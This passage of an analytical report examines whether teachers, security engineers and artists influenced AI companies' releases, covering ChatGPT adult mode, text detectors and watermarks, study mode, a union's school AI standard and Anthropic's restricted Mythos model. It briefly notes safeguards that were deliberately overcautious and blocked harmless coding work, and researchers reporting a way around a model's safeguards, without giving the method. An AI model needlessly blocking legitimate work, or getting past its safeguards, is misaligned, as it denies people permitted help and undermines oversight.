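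OpenAI itself gave its shift to business products as a reason, so this explanation depends least on leaks. The shift began before the council's objection. In December, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told teams to concentrate on the core of ChatGPT through the first quarter, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. In March, the company told the Financial Times that it was dropping "side quests" in favour of productivity tools such as coding assistants. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) linked the retreat to the search for revenue and growing competition from Anthropic.

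OpenAI also closed Sora that week, and nobody has reported that the council asked it to, so the change of strategy could end a consumer product without the council's influence. But erotic text would presumably have cost much less to produce than Sora's videos, so strategy alone might only have postponed adult mode until OpenAI was less busy. The planning papers in which OpenAI ranked its projects would show whether it dropped adult mode to save effort or because of the risk.

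### Grading the case

The indefinite hold is a "change with rival causes". OpenAI's earlier plan is public and the company confirmed the hold, but the council's advice is not the best explanation for it. The council had failed to persuade OpenAI in January, and at least two other pressures, from investors and from the change of strategy, might have led to the hold without the council's advice.

Testing each cause separately can mislead when there are several. If investors and strategy would each have stopped adult mode on its own, removing either one would not change the outcome, so neither would seem to have mattered. The same test could wrongly dismiss the council's influence. It also helps to ask whether the council's advice affected the form of the decision.

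The reason OpenAI gave for dropping the feature is a stronger sign of the council's influence. OpenAI said it lacked "empirical evidence" on erotic chats and users' attachment to AI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. It could have cancelled the feature to save money, or delayed it again because of a faulty filter, without giving that reason. The reason is also close to the council's first argument, and OpenAI had not given it when it postponed the launch a few weeks earlier. But OpenAI's staff had raised the same worry, and the company had been measuring emotional reliance on ChatGPT since at least October. OpenAI may also have cited the lack of evidence because that was a dignified way to drop an embarrassing product.

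The advice may have had more effect once it leaked. The Journal made the "sexy suicide coach" warning public in mid-March, so investors who had never heard of the council could read its objection. OpenAI abandoned its launch plans within two weeks. No source has said that the article changed anyone's mind, but the publicity would explain why advice that OpenAI had overridden in January might have counted in March.

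The grade could rise to "documented change" if a paper from late March gave the council's objection as a reason for the hold. There is no need to look for similar evidence about the December postponement, because it came before the objection. OpenAI's decision to proceed after the January meeting is graded "no change found".

OpenAI also planned to limit adult mode to text and have ChatGPT encourage real-world relationships. That encouragement would have partly addressed the concern about dependence, and the council may have asked for it. But nobody has published the pre-January plan, so these safeguards also rate as "no change found".

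Johansen, one of the eight advisers, had become OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy by August 2026, according to *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). If OpenAI considers reviving adult mode, she may have a more direct say in the decision, but she will no longer be an independent critic.

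## What have teachers changed in AI products for schools?

Teachers have changed AI products for schools more through a contract than through advice. In autumn 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic accepted legally binding rules for AI in schools that an American teachers' union had negotiated, though both companies already had products in schools. OpenAI and Google had earlier asked educators to help design chatbots that tutor students instead of giving them answers, and the educators probably shaped how those chatbots reply. Teachers had less success getting what they first wanted, a reliable way to tell whether a student or ChatGPT had written an essay. OpenAI withdrew one detection tool after six months and held back a far more accurate one.

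### Catching essays by ChatGPT

ChatGPT was released to the public in late 2022, and schools and colleges had spent weeks debating their fears about it when OpenAI offered them a detector for AI-written text, O'Brien and Gecker (2023) reported for the Associated Press. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, published on 31 January 2023, the company trained a language model to tell apart pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI.

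On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier recognised 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. If a teacher used it on 100 students' essays, 20 of them written by ChatGPT, and it performed as it did in that test, it would catch about five of the 20 and wrongly flag about seven of the other 80, so more than half of the students it flagged would have done their own work.

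OpenAI published these figures itself and warned teachers not to rely mainly on the tool. It said it was talking to American educators about what they saw in their classrooms, and it posted a feedback form for teachers, parents and students. ChatGPT, whose release had made teachers want such a tool, had by then been public for about two months, so they could influence the tool but not the decision to release ChatGPT.

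On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the classifier, citing its "low rate of accuracy". Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI knew the rate when it released the tool in January, partly to find out whether such an imperfect detector was useful. Perhaps teachers told OpenAI that it wasn't. OpenAI mentioned "feedback" in its notice but didn't say what it was or who gave it. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* reported that academics were warning that detectors could lead to accusations students would struggle to fight.

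Something other than teachers' input could explain both the launch and the withdrawal of OpenAI's classifier. OpenAI also wanted the classifier to detect automated disinformation, and it had reason to repair its reputation for enabling cheating. It could have withdrawn the classifier because of its own test results.

### The watermark that OpenAI kept back

Classifiers use writing style to estimate whether a chatbot wrote a text, whereas a watermark is a signal deliberately added as the chatbot generates the text. A chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several plausible candidates. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's method slightly adjusts those choices to leave a pattern that another program can detect.

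In a simplified version, a secret key marks half of all words as favoured at each step, and a different half at the next. When several words would do, the chatbot tends to choose a favoured one. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A person would use them about half the time by chance, while the chatbot might use them 60% of the time.

| Length of text | Favoured words expected from a person | Favoured words from the chatbot | Chance that a person reaches the chatbot's count |
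|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 25 | 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 200 words | 100 | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| 400 words | 200 | 240 | Less than 1 in 20,000 |

A watermark is therefore strong evidence about an essay but weak evidence about a short answer. If a student has a different AI model reword the essay, the count drops back towards half, because that model's word choices don't follow the watermark.

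The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had built a watermark for detecting ChatGPT's text. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes the report, which said the watermark was 99.9% effective and had been ready for about a year. One insider told the Journal that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

A survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report, as quoted by Willison (2024) in *4th August 2024*. But almost 30% of ChatGPT's users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text, Search Engine Journal reports. The Decoder (2024) thought concern for the business was the likely reason for the delay.

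After the Journal's report, OpenAI confirmed that the watermark existed and said it was still considering it. Its stated objection was that the watermark survived ordinary paraphrasing but not rewording by another model. The objection is sound, but OpenAI had released the classifier while admitting that people could evade it by editing text. The user survey better explains why OpenAI treated the two tools differently, since a watermark might drive customers away and a classifier does not. The company does not object to watermarks in general, as its image generator was putting invisible ones in pictures by September 2026.

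The grade for the watermark is "no change found". Teachers were known to want a detector, and most of the public apparently wanted one too, but as of August 2024 OpenAI had not released the one it had.

### Chatbots that hold back the answer

OpenAI's next response to the cheating problem was study mode, which it added to ChatGPT in July 2025. The standard version of ChatGPT tends to act as an "answer machine", in the words of the education magazine Edutopia (2026), while study mode asks guiding questions and gives hints. A student who demands the answer gets a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025).

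OpenAI says it wrote the instructions behind study mode with "teachers, scientists, and pedagogy experts". These are system instructions, which ChatGPT receives along with the student's messages and which guide its behaviour. They don't change the underlying model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, the company chose this method because it could revise the instructions quickly, and accepted that the results would sometimes be inconsistent. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later, after learning what worked from experiments and "student feedback". That part of the plan doesn't mention teachers, and students may want something different from a tutor than their teachers do.

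Students could also leave study mode at any time. Education Week (2025) reported that OpenAI told reporters at the launch it had no guardrail against this, and BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* adds that parents could not lock a child into it. OpenAI defended the general approach as "learner-led". That makes some sense for college students, for whom it designed the feature, but it also opened study mode to high school students. Study mode is of limited help to teachers worried about copied homework, because it mainly helps students who were not going to copy.

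The way study mode replies is a "claimed change", because OpenAI named the kinds of expert it had worked with but did not publish the instructions as they were before those experts contributed. The decision to make study mode optional is graded "no change found", because nobody has said what the teachers advised about it.

Google, which makes the LearnLM family of models adapted for teaching, has described its work with educators in more detail. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) numbers the participants in the early work from P1 to P116.

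| Activity | Participants |
|---|---|
| Workshops | 94 |
| Initial interviews | 3 |
| Co-design exercises | 9 |
| User studies | 10 |

Google set out to involve learners, policymakers and academic researchers as well as teachers, so the total is not a count of teachers. Four in five participants took part only through workshops, and nine did the co-design exercises, in which participants come closest to making the product. According to the report, the participants helped shape the project's goals and how Google evaluated its tutor. Such evaluations influence what the engineers then try to improve, as do the physicians' scoring criteria for ChatGPT's health answers.

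By the end of 2024 Google had stopped looking for one definition of good teaching. *LearnLM* (2024) argues that ideal behaviour for an AI tutor is "prohibitively difficult to define" across so many ages, subjects and cultures. Google instead trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer gives it, such as "do not give away the answer", even when a student tries to get round them. To test the model, Google compared it with other systems in three stages. In the first, education experts played particular learners and talked to pairs of AI tutors.

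With study mode, the student therefore decides whether ChatGPT will hold back the answer, while LearnLM is meant to leave that decision to the teacher or the firm that built the classroom software. A teacher benefits only if the software offers such a setting and the student does the homework in that software, because any general chatbot will still give the answer.

The influence of Google's participants on its goals and tests is also a "claimed change", but it is better supported than OpenAI's because Google published how it involved people and how many took part. As with OpenAI, a record of the earlier plan is missing.

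### An academy paid for by AI companies

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, founded the National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025 with its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers. Klein (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*, reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million over five years. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million (including $2 million in technical resources) and Anthropic $500,000, according to Particle.news' *Teachers’ Union and Tech Giants Launch $23 Million AI Academy*.

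The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about a tenth of the American teaching workforce, at an average cost of less than $60 per teacher. In *AFT to Launch National Academy for AI Instruction*, the American Federation of Teachers promised free training to all 1.8 million members, starting with those in schools.

The American Federation of Teachers argued that AI would enter classrooms anyway and that teachers should decide how. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said the academy aimed to be neither a "cheerleader" nor a "detractor", according to the union's *In the AI revolution, who gets to lead the nation’s classrooms?* (2026). In a sponsored text for the Education Writers Association, the union also promised that teachers at the academy would "co-create tools, offer feedback to developers" and help shape how schools use them.

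Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) says the companies also expected to gain a "wealth of information" from the hub about adapting their products to the classroom. That information would be useful to the companies whether or not it led to better products for teachers.

About 50 teachers attended a session in March 2026 to learn how to build AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps, which suggests what co-creating tools means in practice. Education Week (2026) describes a Brooklyn science teacher, Jing Liang Guan, who was interested in a tool that could check his lessons for gaps and confusing wording. Teachers who build such tools gain control over how they use AI, but they have no more say than any other customer over the underlying model, which somebody else designed and released.

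No account of the academy mentions a feature that a company added, dropped or delayed because of what teachers said there. Its rating as a channel for product advice is therefore "no change found".

### From a seat at the table to a contract

Within a year, the union was asking for less AI in schools. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies in 2025, but that in May 2026 Weingarten called for wide limits on students' use of technology. She wanted no screens up to second grade, no student use of AI in elementary school, and no companion chatbots for students under 16.

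On 9 September the union and Microsoft announced an agreement with ten binding principles. It followed "months of intense negotiations", according to the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce ‘National AI Safety & Privacy Standard’* (2026). The agreement bars Microsoft from training its models on student or teacher data, with a narrow safety exception, and from selling the data or using it for advertising. It also bans features designed to make students emotionally dependent or keep them engaged longer than a task requires, according to the Associated Press story *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (ABC News, 2026). Outside auditors check compliance. Districts can cancel their contracts and seek damages if Microsoft breaks the rules, according to Gioino's *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (2026).

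Anthropic accepted the same standard on 10 November. The standard covers the company's existing agreements with school districts (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). Anthropic had launched Claude for Teachers, its product for schools, in July (何, 2026, *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準*), so the union was bargaining over products already on the market rather than being consulted before release.

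The agreement is narrower than some of the publicity suggests. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) covers products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose office, search and communication software, even where schools pay for it. Once companies have removed anything that identifies a student or teacher, they may use technical data to improve their products, but not to train generative models. The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it.

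It is also unclear which schools have the protections. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said they would apply from 1 November to every district the company works with, whether or not the district did anything. But the agreement binds a company only towards customers that have "opted in to the principles". *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* (Merod, 2026) described the protections as "available" to all districts from 1 November. A month later, a Microsoft executive said about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the standard to their contracts (Keierleber, *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*). They would not have needed to add it if the protections applied automatically, as Smith said.

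The agreement meets only one of Weingarten's three demands from May, the one about companion chatbots, and only in school products. Josh Golin, who runs the online safety group Fairplay, called the agreement's safety terms meaningful but said it did not address whether AI belongs in classrooms. He worried that schools would take good privacy terms as a reason to use the product. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it did too little about children's learning and well-being.

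Another objection is that the company that signed the standard also funds the union's academy, as the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) points out. The site is a partisan opponent of the union's leadership, but the conflict of interest is real, because the academy is the body that can remove a company from the standard for a serious breach. Districts that adopt the terms can enforce them without the academy, which limits the damage if the academy is lenient.

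The new terms are a "change with rival causes". The union's public demands can be compared with the signed text, and companies seldom volunteer to pay damages, which suggests that the union had some influence. But a week before Microsoft's announcement, New York City had suspended AI use for a year for pupils through middle school, and Los Angeles had gone further and included high schools. More than 250 child-safety experts and groups had called for a moratorium in April. The talks with Microsoft began before the two cities acted, so the bans did not start them, but they may well have persuaded Microsoft to sign. Drafts from the summer would help show whether they did. Microsoft's older contracts with districts would show how much of the standard was new, since the company may already have promised not to train on school data.

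OpenAI said in September that it was discussing a similar agreement. Google, the largest supplier of technology to American schools, did not say whether it would offer one, although Weingarten had contacted the company before the announcement. Google had involved educators in deciding how an AI tutor should teach, but Keierleber reports that it has since told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. In early December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

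## Why did security firms get a new model before the public did?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about fifty organisations that build or protect important software, and kept it from everyone else. Anthropic appears to have restricted the model because of its own tests, and the security firms joined as it put the restriction in place. The firms could use the model free for weeks and act on what they found, which is more than most professions get before a launch. But nobody has reported that Anthropic asked them whether it should release the model.

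### What the partners received

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws that developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The same skill helps both defenders and attackers, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

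The programme, Project Glasswing, had eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay for their usage. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

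The partners were to use the model only for defence and to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they’re able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on the lessons and on any repaired flaws it could disclose. These terms concern the partners' software, not Anthropic's plans for the model, so Glasswing began as early access rather than consultation.

Anthropic also chose employers as partners, rather than individual engineers or their professional bodies. Several partners later told the company that they were finding bugs more than ten times faster. Finding bugs faster helps the partners' customers, but people who do this work for a living might have had questions about it, and Anthropic's announcements do not mention consulting them.

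### Six weeks from first use to launch

Anthropic described most of the sequence in the model's system card. Staff spent 24 hours checking that an early version would not damage the company's own systems, then made it available for internal use on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws without human guidance. Anthropic wrote that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners "based on these findings". Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this decision.

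Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by the launch on 7 April. Anthropic must therefore have tested the model, decided to restrict access and recruited the first partners within a few weeks of 24 February. Its concern had already become public before the launch, when an error in its publishing system leaked a draft blog post warning of serious new cybersecurity risks, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

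Outsiders may still have contributed to the decision to restrict the release. Anthropic gave the model to government bodies and other testers and used their results in its risk assessment. It was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials. But it has not said what any of them advised about the release, and no earlier plan for a general release is public. This report therefore classifies the restriction as "no change found", and Anthropic's internal tests are the most likely cause.

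### What the partners changed

The partners had some influence over how the programme ran. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal the partners had asked for the programme's confidentiality agreements. If so, the secrecy is a "claimed change". Anthropic later let partners share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. This loosening is a "change with rival causes", because the spokeswoman said Anthropic had adapted the terms as the programme matured, but Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, was also objecting that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks.

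By 22 May, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had repaired 75. Several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to write repairs. In some cases, maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked yet, and Anthropic sent 1,129 of those. Anthropic did not say whether it slowed down for anyone.

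These maintainers had the least say and some of the heaviest work. A company such as Microsoft can assign engineers to a backlog of repairs, while a volunteer has to find time for them. Anthropic responded in August by announcing a $35 million fund of usage credits for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), but these pay for AI use and don't directly pay for maintainers' time.

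The partners may also have influenced who got access next. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says conversations with the software industry and governments "informed how we’ve expanded the program". The new group covered power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely included. It also included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said it would gradually shift more of its support from finding flaws to repairing them, which fits the maintainers' complaints. Both the choice of members and the change of emphasis count as "claimed changes" because there is no record of the earlier plan.

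### The public version and its recall

Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. ITPro reported that it first tried new safeguards on a less capable model, Opus 4.7. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards a general release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

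One explanation is that Anthropic settled for less precise safeguards. In early June it had said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise, and the ones it launched with were strong but deliberately overcautious. Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. It had a commercial reason to hurry, since it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026). No partner is known to have asked for the June date, so the date's grade is "no change found".

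A partner's finding affected deployment. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the less restricted version for Glasswing partners. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a launch partner, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

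Anthropic thought the recall was unjustified and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that other public models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Security engineers outside the programme probably noticed, since ordinary defensive work can look like preparation for an attack.

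The stricter filter is the clearest safeguard change in the case because the old version, Amazon's finding and the new version are all on record. It is still a "change with rival causes". Anthropic considered the finding minor but could not sell the model until the government was satisfied, so the government's order explains the change better than Amazon's report does. Amazon reported a test result, and nobody has said that it recommended a stricter filter.

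Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a bypass is scored on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic proposes to use the scores to decide how urgently to respond. If it does, its partners will have helped write a rule for future safeguards, which is closer to a shared decision than anything in the April terms.

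### Applying for Mythos

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos models without an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Two days |
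| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Independent researchers could not apply until about six months after JPMorganChase got access, and then only for the lowest tier, while existing Glasswing members moved to the highest tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

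It does not attribute the application route to partners' feedback. Security organisations had lobbied for access all spring, but Anthropic had already announced in April that professionals would be able to apply for an exemption if its new safeguards blocked their legitimate work. The route therefore counts as "no change found", though the lobbying may have led Anthropic to include Mythos in it sooner.

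### Publicity and unfair advantage

Some critics thought the secrecy was good marketing. In a personal blog post, Crawford compared it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early text generator that drew enormous attention when the company initially withheld it as too dangerous. The technology writer Om Malik objected that Anthropic named the model, controlled who could use it and decided what story to tell about it (Malik (2026)). He also called Project Glasswing opaque, even though it is named after a butterfly with transparent wings (quoted in Reece (2026)).

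In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the GPT-2 comparison by arguing that OpenAI had acted on a general fear about what machine-written text might do, while Mythos would have given anyone with a credit card ways to attack nearly all software. Evidence from outside Anthropic supports him. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. The danger was real, but it could also bring Anthropic good publicity, and Mozilla's findings don't rule out that the company enjoyed the attention.

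The complaint about unfair advantage is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, and that the two companies now decide who gets it. Selective access also lets them earn money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. Anthropic's main reply has been to widen access. In August it began working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their security products, so that a hospital could receive a suggested fix but couldn't give the model instructions. This protects more hospitals, but it also gives the partners a product that competitors without access cannot match.

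OpenAI similarly gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, in September, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the head start was meant to let businesses deal with weaknesses in their systems. A few days is enough to repair some flaws, but Anthropic reported in May that serious ones took two weeks on average.

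### Two delays decided inside the companies

Neither company needed a profession's advice to postpone a launch later that year. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September over concerns its own researchers had raised. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures caught up.

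On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's newest model because its filters against misuse did not yet meet the standard that he said more capable models require. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the delay, which Amodei may extend in January, covers public release and limits use by Anthropic's own staff but does not stop training. Amodei said separately that Anthropic would experiment with waiting two weeks before using its most advanced models to train new ones, and that he favoured pauses in training as a way for government to slow the industry.

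OpenAI had gone further with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The company says it paused a large training run that summer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

No published account attributes these delays to an affected profession. But the delays show that a leading company will give up weeks of sales when its own staff think a model is unsafe, so a lack of time is a weaker excuse for the short notice OpenAI gave film studios about Sora 2.

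### Why this profession?

The best explanation for giving security engineers early access is that they can use it to prevent harm. An engineer who finds a flaw in April can fix it before an attacker has the same model. An actor with early access to a video generator can report gaps in its filters, but cannot make a face impossible to copy. The ability to fix flaws early also explains why Anthropic included the Linux Foundation and maintainers of free software, who were unlikely to bring in much revenue. For most of the organisations it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

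Security firms' ability to prepare does not fully explain why they got the model early. Teachers could also have used a few months' warning of ChatGPT to rewrite their homework and exams, but OpenAI is not known to have given them any.

Who would be harmed seems to matter more than how quickly and visibly the harm would appear. A copied cartoon mainly hurts its owner, while a flaw in widely used software can hurt governments and the AI company itself. Anthropic noted that the open-source projects it scanned support much of its own infrastructure. The harm from a model like Mythos would also have been quick and visible, since attackers could have used it on the day of release, whereas a narrator who loses work to a synthetic voice may not know why the bookings stopped. But the harm from Sora 2 was quick and visible too, and the studios got no proper consultation.

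The third explanation is that these engineers work for large customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so Anthropic had strong reasons to keep them happy. Yet OpenAI badly wanted Hollywood's studios as customers and still told them late. Money better explains why large firms got the model before individual engineers, who waited until October, than why the profession came ahead of others. Even the order within the profession is ambiguous evidence, because the largest firms also run the software that most people depend on. A list of the applicants Anthropic turned down that spring would help to separate the two explanations. If it refused rich companies with little critical software while admitting small projects with a lot of it, the customers' money mattered less.

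The professions' bargaining positions differ accordingly.

| Profession | What it could do with early access | When harm would show | What the AI company wants from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | Repair flaws before attackers find them | Within days | Safer software, large contracts |
| Film studios and actors | Find gaps in filters, list protected characters and people | Within days | Licences, customers |
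| News publishers | Point out poor sources and overlong summaries | Over months, as readers stop visiting | Articles |
| Doctors | Find dangerous answers | Sometimes within hours, but often in private | Expert grading |
| Teachers | Redesign homework and exams | Over a school year | Use in schools |

Only the security engineers' early work directly lowers the risk of the launch, which makes it easier for the company to release the model. Teachers who asked for six months to rewrite their exams would be asking the company to delay the release for the teachers' benefit. Anthropic's partners never had to ask for a delay, because Anthropic had already decided to wait.

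## How can consultation be told from marketing?

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing the video tool Sora for OpenAI opened it to the public without permission. Fortune (2024) reported that they provided access through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and published an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" with it. OpenAI shut the access down after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*.

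The artists wrote in their letter that OpenAI had invited them as testers and "creative partners" but was really luring them into "art washing", by which they meant promoting Sora as a useful tool for artists. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), they also complained that OpenAI had asked hundreds of artists to find errors and give feedback without fair pay, offering only a competition in which it would showcase selected films. They objected, too, that OpenAI wanted to approve every video before they posted it. The group said it was not against AI. More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*. C21Media's *Sora testers leak text-to-video platform in protest, accuse OpenAI of ‘art washing’* mentions a group of around 300 testers, so many of the signatories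 were probably supporters who had never used Sora.

OpenAI rejected the accusations, The Decoder reports, saying that hundreds of artists had helped it prioritize new features and safeguards. It said that they took part voluntarily, that they had no obligation to give feedback or use Sora, and that they only had to use it responsibly and not share confidential details.

The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI may well have learned from the artists which safeguards mattered most and also used their names for publicity. The artists' effect on features and safeguards is a "claimed change" because no record of the earlier priorities is public. The work was voluntary, but that doesn't answer the complaint about approval, because artists still couldn't post a video that OpenAI disliked and stay in the programme. There is a good reason for such a rule, as a realistic fake from an unreleased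 video generator could do real harm. But the rule would also have meant that the public saw only clips OpenAI had approved, as in an advertisement.

*Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, a later website about the protest, describes the debate the protest started over whether artists can shape generative AI or merely supply technology companies with data and credibility. Outsiders could not settle this question from a letter and a company's reply. Two groups of researchers have asked people who work on AI what their employers do with outside advice.

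### What people inside the companies report

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed nine practitioners from commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the interviewees thought companies ought to involve the public, partly to do good and partly because products that fit people's needs make more money. When asked which methods they had used, most listed methods they had heard of instead. They most often mentioned asking outsiders, usually experts, for feedback on a product's design or usability. The researchers concluded that participation in the labs was piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. Most interviewees had volunteered because they knew the subject, so they would probably have known if deeper involvement were common in their companies.

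Interviewees said that involving people properly takes time and money, and that nobody in the company was clearly responsible for it. They said general-purpose models made it harder, because a company that doesn't know how people will use a model can't easily decide whom to consult or what to ask. Two interviewees brought up "participation washing", which means presenting people's involvement as shared influence when they had no influence. One practitioner recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants, and worried about companies using people's knowledge as a "marketing veneer of responsible AI".

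Interviewees also saw little reason for a company to publish its experience. One thought details of the method might count as intellectual property, and some worried about how publicity would affect their employer's reputation. Some sincere consultations therefore probably go unpublished.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with practice. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, excluding any written by companies, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving outsiders in order to share decision-making power, but only 11% of the people surveyed gave a similar reason for doing it. More wanted to understand people's needs (58%) or make the system easier to use (48%).

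Companies also tended to leave out people who would be affected by a system without using it. In the survey, 32% said their system affected such people, but only 11% had involved them. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Members of an affected profession may or may not be users. A doctor who consults a chatbot at work is a user, whereas an actor whose face a video generator can copy may never use it.

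The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, and eight of the ten interviewees said outsiders were involved mainly at later stages. None had decided a system's purpose together with its intended users or other people it would affect, though three had used outsiders' views to check whether the purpose management had set was worth pursuing. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", and said that after he identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, management cared only about bad press.

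This survey is weak evidence about any particular AI company. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, an online panel, and took their word that they worked on AI. Respondents could describe any system, from a small internal tool to a public chatbot. Still, two teams using different methods found much the same thing: companies consult mostly to improve a product they have already decided to build, and some managers know in advance what they want to hear.

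### How much an announcement is worth

Sincere companies, meaning those willing to change their release plans because of what experts told them, have good reason to announce that they consulted experts. Insincere companies do too, so an outsider can learn little from such an announcement. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 300 of 1,000 companies are sincere, an outsider with no other evidence should be 30% confident that any one of them is sincere.

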